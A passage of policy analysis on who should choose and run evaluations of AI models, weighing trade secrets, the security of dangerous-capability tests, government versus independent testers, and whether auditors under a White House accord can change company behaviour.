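An evaluator can choose tests at random without seeing a model's code or training data. Protecting trade secrets is therefore a weak reason for a developer to insist on choosing its own benchmarks, though a stronger one for limiting an investigation of how it trained the model.

The security objection is strongest for tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon, because the questions and answers could help an attacker. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who sponsored the American AI Security Act, argues that private testers lack the security clearances and capacity to replace government reviews. His argument supports letting cleared government staff, rather than the developer, choose and run those tests. The public would then have to trust the government's account of the results. ARI (2026), writing to the Senate with other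 campaign groups, asks for evaluations that are both transparent and independent, which would be hardest to achieve for these tests.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thinks that choosing better testers will not be enough. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes her as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". In Gujarat, plant operators had reason to care about an honest report because it went to a regulator that could punish them. An AI company that hires an auditor under the White House accord has promised to fix the problems the auditor finds, but the accord contains no legal penalty for breaking that promise.
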